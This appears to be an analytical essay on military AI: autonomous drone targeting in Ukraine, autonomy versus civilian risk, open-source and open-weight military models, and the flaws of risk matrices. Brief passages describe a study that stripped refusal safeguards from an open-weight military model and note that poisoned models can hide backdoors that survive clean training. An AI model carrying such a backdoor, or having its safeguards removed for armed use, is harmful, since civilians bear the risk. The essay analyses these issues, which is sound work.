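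The new method has spread quickly. Trench Art, a military news site, dates its large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range strike drones to 2026. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites one unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 American-designed Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance. That figure counts drones used, not targets hit. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The two figures cover different periods and targets, so they cannot be used to calculate a hit rate.

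The best-known estimate of effectiveness, from a think-tank report described by Breaking Defense (2025), is a "three- or four-fold" increase in the odds of hitting a Russian target. This is plausible where jamming would otherwise defeat most drones. But a hit rate measures how often weapons hit their intended targets and leaves out wrongful strikes.

Manufacturers' claims do not always match soldiers' experience. The Ukrainian company TAF Drones says its "Last Mile" module works without a link and against moving targets, according to *Stop Saying “AI”*. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive, told the same outlet that Russia had done better by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. A soldier's complaint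 is better evidence than an advertisement, though it may be out of date within months because these products change quickly.

South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can capture fixed targets without an operator in an emergency, using software trained on more than 800,000 images. *Stop Saying “AI”* calculates that these images would make less than ten hours of film and raises the question of whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen still images can be more varied than continuous film. A buyer would learn more from the missile's error rate on vehicles and landscapes that were not in the training images than from the number of images.

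CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) found that Ukrainian software could recognise and track targets and navigate, but that systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

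Reports from late 2026 suggest that this is changing. Some Russian drones and missiles can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026). On 2 December, Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with drones that had autonomous guidance. The attack killed nine people (Shandra, *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine*, 2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming had forced the drones to choose targets with their onboard systems (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). He also said that drones knocked off target now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, 2026).

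Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war, and his two statements could describe different things. A drone might recognise a new target, or it might dive into whatever is below it. Investigators would need the drones' software or flight data to tell which happened. Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with weapons aimed at fixed coordinates, so the nine deaths do not show how much harm autonomy added. If Beskrestnov is right, a defender's jamming can cause a drone sent to a chosen target to select another one over a city. Designers could instead make a drone disarm itself when it loses its target.

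### What is known about the Lancet

A loitering munition flies over an area until it has a target and then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy could do this by itself in the late 1980s, but it looked only for radar signals, so its behaviour was fairly predictable.

Russia has used the Lancet widely in Ukraine, but how much the drone does without a human operator is less certain. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe it as identifying targets independently, but then say only that it "reportedly" includes AI-based targeting. They also note that a loitering munition may switch between attacks authorised by a person and attacks carried out by AI. Finding a suitable processor in a Lancet's wreckage would therefore show what the drone could do, but not whether a person or AI chose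 its last target.

A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 against retreating fighters, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had selected and killed a person without an operator, although news stories reported a first autonomous killing.

### Why one autonomy score misleads

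Moving, finding and attacking are separate functions. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation for a ground robot on a combat mission. This automates the robot's movement but does not choose whom to attack. A long-range drone that follows a programmed route to fixed coordinates is also highly autonomous in flight, though a person selected the target before take-off.

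The setting matters as much as the functions, as a few weapons show:

| Weapon | What it does by itself | Targets | Limits in area or time | Chance to abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Finds, selects and engages | Missiles and aircraft | Radar coverage; perhaps a minute to decide | Yes, even after launch, but with little time |
| LITAVR interceptor drone | Steers to a target that a person has confirmed | Aircraft, mainly drones | Lock-on at up to about 2 km | Yes, the pilot can detonate it in flight |
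| Hornet with AI guidance | Detects, tracks and engages | Vehicles and other ground targets | Range of more than 200 km | Probably only while a link remains |
| Remotely piloted armed drone | Some navigation | Whatever its crew selects | Can watch an area for hours | Yes, until shortly before impact |

*LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes the second of these. After the operator sees the target and presses a button, the drone flies to it on its own. A scale that counted automated functions would score LITAVR lower than Patriot, but it would not capture that the operator can still stop the attack or that few civilians are likely to be in the sky nearby.

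Limits on area and time reduce n, the number of harmless objects that the weapon encounters, even if the software gets no better. Suppose a drone searches a town with 5,000 civilian vehicles and has Patriot's error rate of one in 20,500 for each. The chance that it mistakes at least one for a target is:

1 − (1 − 1/20,500)^5,000 ≈ 22%

An image detector that mistakes one in 20 harmless objects for targets would almost certainly make this error where there are many such objects, but might never make it over an empty stretch of sea.

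Two cases show that the more autonomous weapon can be safer for civilians. In 2003, the largely automatic Patriot system defended a fixed area against ballistic missiles, which have distinctive flight paths. The public inquiries into its failures describe the deaths of three airmen and no civilians. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People flew the drone, selected the car and ordered the strike after watching it for about eight hours. The Pentagon later admitted that they had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber.

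These two cases were chosen for contrast, so they can't establish an average, but they do refute the idea that weapons can be ranked by risk to civilians on their degree of autonomy alone. A Patriot-style automatic mode would still be very poorly suited to selecting cars as targets in Kabul. Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, draws a similar distinction from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. His example of "structured airspace" needs some care, because the airspace over Kuwait also looked structured on paper in 2003.

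### The case against autonomy itself

Critics of autonomous weapons can accept all this and still object to autonomy in any setting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that modern AI can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, which makes weapons that use it unpredictable in ways the Harpy was not. A border patrol weapon could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, starting a fight neither government wanted.

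Weapons that run the same software can also all make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 pilots each have an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, about ten wrongful strikes will result. If 1,000 drones share an update that has a 1% chance of making all of them attack the wrong vehicle, the expected number is still ten, but there is a small chance of 1,000 wrongful strikes at once. A government has good reason to fear the second case more, especially if the victims belong to a nuclear-armed neighbour.

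The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and by 2025 were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year. The need for pilots limits how many of these can attack at once. Software that needs no pilot removes that limit, and other forces can copy the software. Even a low error rate could then lead to many deaths.

Accountability is harder to assess. Ramos authorised his men to fire on what turned out to be the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and he immediately told his commander that he was responsible. A machine cannot accept responsibility in this way, but Lewis argues that today's autonomous weapons leave no gap in responsibility because they are tools that people develop, approve and deploy.

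The Patriot cases only partly support Lewis's reply. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Responsibility was spread among programmers, trainers, planners and operators, and little of it reached anyone senior. But people were at the controls, so this spreading of responsibility is an objection to complex automation in general.

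These arguments are a good reason to test autonomous weapons more strictly and limit how many an army may release at once, but a weaker reason to rank every autonomous weapon as riskier than every other military use of AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight wherever machine learning is essential to a system and contributes to decisions about lethal force, "with or without human oversight". Their proposal would cover System C but not an automatic gun that follows simple programmed rules.

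### American and British plans

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, intended to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon aims to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

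The command's name may be misleading, because it works on all kinds of uncrewed systems, including drones that people steer. Its stated mission includes building them rapidly, at scale and at low cost. The mission statement does not mention testing or civilian harm, which other rules such as Directive 3000.09 may still govern. The command could improve safety by setting one testing standard for the whole military, or it could spread the same flaw to every service.

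In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, Britain promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Such a network speeds up attacks even if no weapon in it selects its own targets. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), a critique for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and about the defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm. If the ministry doesn't record that harm now, it will have no baseline for judging whether the new systems increase it.

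Companies are also working on aircraft that plan and fight for much longer without instructions. *Stop Saying “AI”* reports that the German firm Helsing has let its Centaur software, supervised by a person on board, fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a piloted one. Helsing says the software can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. The value of that experience depends on how realistic the simulator is, and the company has an interest in making it sound impressive.

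### The missing comparison

Lewis adopts the standard, proposed by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, that an autonomous weapon should pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would. To apply it, an army needs casualty figures for both in similar operations. Such comparisons are feasible, as analysts in Afghanistan showed when they examined several hundred incidents of civilian harm and found that drones were more likely to cause civilian casualties there than crewed aircraft. People controlled both, so the difference was not due to machines selecting targets.

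No comparable public figures exist for the Lancet, the Hornet or the drones over Kyiv. Armies seldom publish their tests, and most claims about performance come from manufacturers seeking orders or governments at war. Casualty reports rarely distinguish drones that chose their own targets from drones whose pilots chose for them. For example, *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026) gives totals for a whole day of attacks of every kind.

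The Patriot shootdowns are well documented largely because the victims were allied airmen. The Tornado's investigators had its data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. When a drone hits a civilian car after losing the link to its operator, the drone's onboard memory may be destroyed, and the army that launched it may hold the only other record of the sensor data its software used.

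## Whether open-source tools lower the risk

The force that launches a drone often holds the only copy of its software, so outsiders can't check the program or the strike. Open-source parts may help, because anyone can examine them. Supporters also say that an army can run them on closed networks and that no supplier can take them away. How much they lower the risk depends on what the developer has published, since code, weights and data allow different checks. It also depends on whose risk an assessor counts, because publishing a tool may make it safer for a careful army while also making it available to forces that use it carelessly.

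| Claim | Open code | Open weights | Open data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can inspect it | They can read the program's instructions | They can test the model, but the numbers don't explain its behaviour | They can look for wrong labels, gaps and planted examples |
| Others can repeat the tests | Yes, with the same inputs | Yes, with the same questions | Yes, if the test set is public too |
| An army can use it on a closed network | Yes | Yes, with suitable computers | Yes, but the copy ages |
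| No supplier can change it or cut it off | True of a copy the army holds | True of a copy the army holds | True of a copy the army holds |
| The developer can recall every copy | No | No | No |

### Open code: inspection and exposure

According to the US Department of Defense's *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022), public code receives continuous and broad review, which can catch defects that a small team would miss. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each reader has an independent 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw within a year. The chance that at least one of n readers notices it is:

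1 − 0.98^n

If each person who reads a program's code has an independent 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 10% with five readers and about 98% with 200. But an open-source program may not get 200 readers, and some of those it gets may be attackers. Even after someone notices the flaw, it stays in the program until someone fixes it.

All three problems arose in 2026 with PHP, an open-source programming language used by some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that two dangerous flaws had been in the public code for more than a decade. Researchers found worrying bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so the bugs stayed in the code. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that the maintainers had known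 of the problem for two years. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif developed working attacks with the help of AI and reported them privately.

On 21 October, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, a day earlier than planned because word had leaked. Under certain conditions, the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (The PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details that would have helped people protect themselves (*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, 2026).

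Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, days before the fixes came out. Mass activity followed soon after the fixes, when many servers still ran outdated versions. Whittaker nevertheless judged that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted. A month later, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that remained because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

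Public access to the code therefore helped researchers find the flaws, but finding them took years, and access did not guarantee a complete repair. Reviewers' time is scarce even when code is open. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and resources. AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search code for flaws. The episode doesn't show that open code is less safe than closed code, whose flaws outsiders may never hear about. An army's closed network makes a vulnerable component harder to attack, but someone has to carry each update into the network, so the flaw may remain there longer.

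American policy favours open-source software but requires checks on it. Under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, the department's organisations must use freely licensed open-source software before they buy supported or proprietary products. For any substantial open-source component, they must examine who controls the project, how carefully its members review contributions, and whether an adversary could influence it. They must also list every component of a system, including those that other components depend on. After a disclosure like PHP's, an army can use this list to find which of its systems need the update.

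The 2022 memo identifies two dangers specific to open source. Adversaries could insert malicious code into a component the department relies on, and careless sharing of the department's own code could reveal valuable innovations. The memo also warns that rejecting all software that is open source, merely for that reason, may conflict with American procurement rules. Under this policy, open-source components are eligible for use but still subject to review.

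### Open weights: what a test of EdgeRunner can establish

Reading the code reveals much less about a language model than about ordinary software, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Evaluators have to ask the model questions and grade its answers. Open weights help because everyone can test the same version.

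*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a military model made by the American company EdgeRunner AI. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. It then compared the result with OpenAI's closed GPT-5 on four sets of military questions. Each model answered at three settings for how much it reasons before replying.

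| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | No clear difference | No clear difference | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medicine | 446 | No clear difference | No clear difference | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

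EdgeRunner did better than GPT-5 in three of the 12 comparisons and worse in two. This is impressive for a model that fits on a laptop, but the paper's claim of "parity" goes further than the results. In the other seven comparisons, the difference was too small or the test too short for a statistically significant result, which doesn't show that the models are equally good. In combat medicine at medium reasoning, for example, EdgeRunner made 32% more errors than GPT-5, and the paper counts this as a tie. The comparison also used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which newer closed models have since overtaken.

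AI helped write three of the four test sets, using a modified version of the process that generated EdgeRunner's training data. The researchers removed close duplicates, but questions in a similar style could still favour their model. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber set from scratch, and neither model had a clear advantage on it at any setting.

Outsiders can download gpt-oss-20b but cannot repeat these tests, because the company withholds the questions on national security grounds and reports only relative scores. American military personnel and civil servants may ask to audit the data and methods. Keeping the questions secret has some merit, because other developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. But it also means that starting from an open-weight model gives the public little assurance about the finished product. OpenAI has not published the training data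 for gpt-oss-20b either, so nobody outside OpenAI can search them for planted or unlawful material.

The tests also measure knowledge of military doctrine. A model that correctly answers questions about the targeting manual may still summarise an intercepted message wrongly, so a buyer who wants to use EdgeRunner in a tool like System C would need different tests.

### Control over the copy

A more certain benefit is that an army with its own copy of a model can keep using it when the connection fails. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy a data centre or the connection to it, and that secrecy rules keep classified work off public networks. They also found that the local model was slower on laptops. In their measurements, gpt-oss-20b produced 95 tokens a second on a powerful laptop and 23 on a light one, while GPT-5 produced 155 over the internet.

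A stored copy also stays as it was when the army tested it. No supplier can alter it remotely or withdraw it during a contract dispute. An American appeals court accepted the possibility of such interference as a security risk in Anthropic's case. But a stored copy does not receive automatic repairs either. The 2022 memo lists freedom to modify open code as an advantage, yet advises against creating versions that only the department uses, because the department would have to maintain them alone. A model fine-tuned for soldiers is such a version, so when the original developer publishes better weights, the military supplier has to repeat the tuning and the tests.

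Running a model locally can also increase the scale of an operation. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5 examine a stream of information every minute would cost $14,454 per user each year in cloud fees. A local model has no per-query fee, so commanders have less reason to limit how many people or places the software monitors.

Most of these benefits come from having a copy of the software, which does not need to be public. A supplier can install a closed model on a government's own computers under a contract that forbids unapproved changes. Under the 2022 memo, programmes that pay for custom software are to take delivery of its source code as far as practicable. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the new instruction bars staff from entering non-public code or designs into generative AI services outside the department's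 systems. Either a closed or an open-weight model can satisfy this rule if it runs on those systems. An army can therefore gain much of the control it wants without making the model public, if it has the money and bargaining power to obtain such a contract, which smaller armed forces may lack.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military tool they built from Meta's Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The researchers designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and provide information for operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.

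Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorised. But it had already published the weights and had few ways to enforce those terms. RSIS (2025) points out that others can modify a released model, such as Llama 3, for purposes its licence forbids. A closed supplier can at least suspend a customer's account, although that doesn't help if the customer hides its identity.

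How much China gained is uncertain. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, but they didn't define performance or say whether the tool had entered service. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice president, doubted that 100,000 military dialogue records could achieve much when developers train language models on trillions of tokens. Her comparison understates what ChatBIT could do, because it was built on Llama, which Meta had already trained on a much larger dataset. She also had an interest in playing down the episode. The case is strong evidence that a use restriction can fail, but it does little to show that the failure changed the military balance.

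In the same month that Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. According to *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Scale AI's Defense Llama and the PLA's ChatBIT together, as demonstrated systems for command, targeting and writing reports. Scale AI had Meta's legal permission to use Llama and the PLA did not, but both had access to the technology.

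Open code spreads just as easily. ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot that keeps a drone stable and flies it along a programmed route. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service used it in Operation Spiderweb, in which drones launched from trucks attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia. Chris Anderson, one of the project's founders, recognised the software in footage of the attack. ArduPilot's licence allows use for any purpose, so it permits Russia to use the code too. Under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, a licence that forbids military use is not open source, so Llama, with its restrictions, is only an open-weight model.

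Years of civilian flying have exposed many faults in the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, so an army can have some assurance that a drone using it will reach the right area. Civilian flying provides little evidence about whether the drone will hit the right object, because ArduPilot does not choose the target. ArduPilot can still make weapons more common, since a manufacturer that gets flight control for free can spend its money on the warhead and the targeting software.

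Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) treat refusals of legitimate military questions as a defect. They removed most of these refusals from a model based on open weights, with little loss of performance on other military tasks. Medics and bomb-disposal officers do need answers about weapons, but an armed group with the same weights and enough skill can remove the same safeguards.

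Armies that reuse civilians' work may also endanger them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and that it is unsettled how this applies to shared models, data and computers. They want states to agree on legal boundaries for open-source contributions. A hobbyist who once improved an autopilot remains a civilian and has hardly joined the fighting, but a data centre that runs both a university's research and an army's model would be much harder to classify.

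### Chinese weights in other countries' forces

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. An army in a rival state that wants the best published model and full control of its copy may therefore have to rely on a Chinese developer. If the army ran the model on a closed network, the developer could not read the army's questions, change the model or switch it off. The remaining danger is that the developer, or someone who tampered with its data, put something harmful into the model before publication. In the experiments on data poisoning, hidden behaviour could survive later training on clean data and escape ordinary tests.

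This is not evidence that any Chinese model contains a backdoor. American models are also difficult to inspect without their training data. But a US government department can question an American developer, demand its records and take it to court, and has little hope of doing the same with a Chinese developer.

The Pentagon's checks for foreign influence work better for open code than for open weights. Reviewers can see in a code project's history who proposed each change and ask who approved it. A developer usually publishes weights as finished files, without a record of which examples produced which behaviour. The 2026 instruction requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A team using an open-weight model can record the exact version but often not the datasets.

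An army can choose a weaker model from a country it trusts, as EdgeRunner did with gpt-oss-20b, or restrict a Chinese one to tasks whose results its staff can check. Summarising public repair manuals is a more suitable task than reading intercepted messages for a target list. The choice is harder for a small state that cannot train a strong model. It may have to choose between a Chinese model whose weights it controls and an American service that Washington or the supplier could withdraw.

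### The defenders' reply

Defenders of openness can answer that spread matters only if publication gives others something they would otherwise lack. Clegg argues that a global standard for open-source AI will emerge whether or not the United States takes part, so it is better for democracies to lead it. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China away from such technology. The argument has grown stronger since 2024 because Chinese developers now publish more capable models than Llama, so withholding Llama would not deny the PLA a capable model.

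The earlier System C example, in which 1,000 nominations and tired reviewers led to 25 wrongful strikes, can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the developer publishes the tool, outsiders find faults, and the share of wrong nominations falls from 5% to 3%. The army now carries out 15 wrongful strikes. If two other forces adopt the tool and use it in the same way, the total rises to 45, even though the tool is more accurate than before.

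That calculation assumes the two other forces would have carried out no such strikes without the published tool. If they would have used a worse tool, with 8% of nominations wrong, each would have made 40 wrongful strikes. Publication would then have reduced the total from 105 to 45. The effect of sharing a tool therefore depends on what the new users would have done without it, and nobody has measured that for Llama or ArduPilot.

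The reply is convincing for general-purpose language models and autopilots, which have many substitutes. It is much weaker for a finished targeting tool that engineers have tuned on secret data and tested in war, because few other forces could build an equivalent. The Pentagon draws a similar distinction for its own code. Its memo encourages the release of software for routine functions but describes open release as generally inappropriate for software that implements critical military technology.

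### Systems A and C

System A, the engine-fault predictor, is a good candidate for openness. If an air force publishes its code, airlines that fly the same engine can check it for errors and repeat the tests on their own records. Data would be the most useful thing to share, because serious failures are rare and a single fleet has few examples. But publishing all the repair records could reveal how many aircraft are fit to fly, so an air force might share them only with allies and the manufacturer. If a rival obtained the software, its transport aircraft would become more reliable, which would give it a modest military advantage but pose little danger to civilians.

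Openness could also improve assurance for System C. Inspectors who read its code might find that it raises a person's score when they change phones. With the training data, they might find loose labels like those reported for Lavender. With only the weights, they could test for such errors but not trace where they came from. None of these materials would show how long officers spent checking each name or how many civilian deaths their commanders would accept.

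Publication would also show the enemy which habits to change and give other forces a ready-made way to select people for attack. For C, a government could instead let independent inspectors with security clearances examine all the code, weights and data together, without releasing any of them. There would be fewer inspectors than readers of a public project, and the government would choose them, so their independence would need protection.

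Even a thorough inspection would not change C's purpose. The extra oversight that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose would apply whether C was built entirely from open-source parts or kept secret.

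## Whether military AI can be divided into benign and risky on principle

An inspector who has read all of System C's code must still decide whether an army may use it. A ministry with hundreds of applications would like a rule for such decisions. A rule that divides benign uses from risky ones can be principled by being exact or by being consistent. An exact rule classifies every application without any need for judgement. A consistent rule treats like cases alike, for stated reasons that others can challenge, but may leave hard cases to judgement. Most objections to dividing military AI are strong against an exact rule but much weaker against a consistent one.

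### Systems and uses

In *Stop Saying “AI”*, Nathan Wood and six colleagues survey military AI from autonomous weapons to email assistants and conclude that nobody should criticise or regulate "AI" as such. They compare it to electricity, which has too many applications for it to make sense to ask whether armies should be allowed to have it. They add that one can rarely judge from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. If they are right, it is a mistake in principle to sort products into benign and risky ones.

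The natural reply is to classify uses, and the paper's examples support this. GAMECHANGER is an application for searching the Pentagon's policies, which together are more than 100 times as long as *War and Peace*. Wood and colleagues have few worries about it because it mainly finds documents and leaves people to read them. But if a language model rewrote the same policies in plainer words, it could replace a legal term with an everyday synonym, and an officer who relied on the new wording might break the law.

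The paper is less consistent about language models in general. It warns elsewhere against judging a whole type of technology, yet it calls language models "highly risky" even for routine office work, partly because someone may have poisoned their training data. A poisoned model that drafts canteen rotas can do far less harm than one that summarises orders. But Wood and colleagues are right that office work affects military decisions, so an assessor has to find out who acts on a model's output.

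Classifying uses requires a way to tell them apart, and a workable one is to go by the decision that the output informs. System B, for example, has one use when it helps a driver choose a road and another when it helps an analyst look for missile shelters. A category such as "image analysis" is too broad to be useful, and a separate entry for every image would be unmanageable.

### Uses that change

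An air force could use System B for disaster relief one week and to help nominate targets the next. Something similar has happened with the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* describes how officials used it in 2024 to map road closures and find areas that aid had not reached. It was Maven's first use for a hurricane. One official said that practice outside the military's comfort zone would "enable us to be more effective no matter where we go". In 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before it existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

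Later uses did not make the hurricane work less benign, but its low risk was not evidence about the risk of the next use. The practice staff gained from the hurricane work may also have made them faster at targeting.

A ministry can respond by reclassifying an application whenever its use changes. The Pentagon's directive already requires a new review if a weapon's mission or targets change substantially, and Conn and colleagues want developers to update their records when the intended use changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a civilian scheme, calls for reassessment after any change in an AI agent's capabilities, tools or context.

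These triggers can miss a change in who receives the output. Suppose System B's marks go into a shared database, and the staff who run System C start searching it. Nobody has altered B or given its analysts a new task, yet its errors can now contribute to a strike. The air force would need to log who receives B's output and review the classification before giving anyone new access.

A use can also turn out to be riskier than anyone knew. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines officers who consult a language model about targets. Under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, which leads the model to favour speed over accuracy. Discovering this changes what people know about the risk but not the model or its task, so most rules on repeat reviews would not apply.

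Kwik therefore wants approval to remain provisional after an army starts using a system. The army would collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and could restrict the system immediately. He offers this as good practice and does not think existing law clearly requires it. Commanders may object that they cannot plan a campaign around a tool they might suddenly lose, but air forces accept the same inconvenience when they ground a fleet after an unexplained crash.

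### Combining several criteria

Suppose officials score each use from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) for its data, its autonomy and its role in targeting. System C, with good data and an officer who approves each entry, might score 1, 1 and 3. A supply robot with mediocre maps and a remote supervisor might score 2, 2 and 1. Both average 1.67, even though System C helps to choose whom to kill and the robot delivers water. If officials class each system by its highest score instead, System C gets a 3 and the robot a 2.

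ARC uses both an average and a maximum. It covers AI agents in companies and public bodies, and assessors score up to 12 dimensions from 1 to 3, including autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. The tiers work as follows:

- low risk: every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5;
- medium risk: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5;
- high risk: any score is 3, or the agent has the highest of five autonomy levels.

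Under these rules, the average score can't help to separate low risk from medium, although Liu and colleagues say it does. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out the low tier. The distinction therefore depends only on the highest score and the separate autonomy level.

Relying on the highest score prevents a good score from hiding a bad one, but it becomes stricter with each criterion officials add. With three criteria, 19 of the 27 possible combinations contain a 3. With 12, 527,345 of 531,441 do, or about 99%. Real uses are not spread evenly over the combinations, but System A, the engine-fault predictor, illustrates the effect. Its repair records could reveal how many aircraft are fit to fly, so an assessor might give it a 3 for data sensitivity. It would then be in the same tier as the armed drone, and the tiers would not help reviewers decide which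 to examine first.

*AURA* (2025), another framework for AI agents, reports the average and a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread. With equal weights, the variance is 0.89 for C's scores and 0.22 for the robot's, so an official would notice the difference. But C's variance would be the same if its single 3 were for data, which would require a different response.

All these formulas treat the criteria as interchangeable. The role in targeting mainly affects how much harm an error could do, data mainly affect how often errors happen, and autonomy affects whether anyone can catch them. It makes more sense for officials to ask first whether an output could contribute to serious harm, through targeting or otherwise, and then use data and autonomy to decide which safeguards to require. For example, a water-carrying robot with bad maps would need better maps but not a minister's approval.

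### What risk matrices get wrong

Many official schemes place likelihood and severity on a grid. In a simple one, both run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The risk rating is low if neither is high, medium if one is, and high if both are.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but mild | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 | Medium |
| Less frequent but more serious | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | Low |

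The risk rated low is almost four times as large as the one rated medium. In 2008, the risk analyst Anthony Cox used a grid like this to show that a risk matrix can be worse than guessing. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains that the problem arises when more severe harms are less likely. For example, if likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, every risk rated medium has a product below 0.125 and every risk rated low has a product of at least 0.125, so the matrix ranks every pair of medium and low risks in the wrong order.

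The worst accidents are often the rarest, because people work hardest to prevent them. System A's false alarms may be frequent but do little harm, while wrongful strikes that begin with System C are rarer and deadly.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. More severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix never put a larger risk in a lower class than a smaller one. The researchers produced such a reversal only by adding invented cases that fitted the pattern in the data. The low class did include risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. Their test is reassuring about blood banks, which know how often infections occur, but an army about to field a new targeting tool has no such figures. *Problems with Risk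 Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that scarce data are also one reason people choose matrices.

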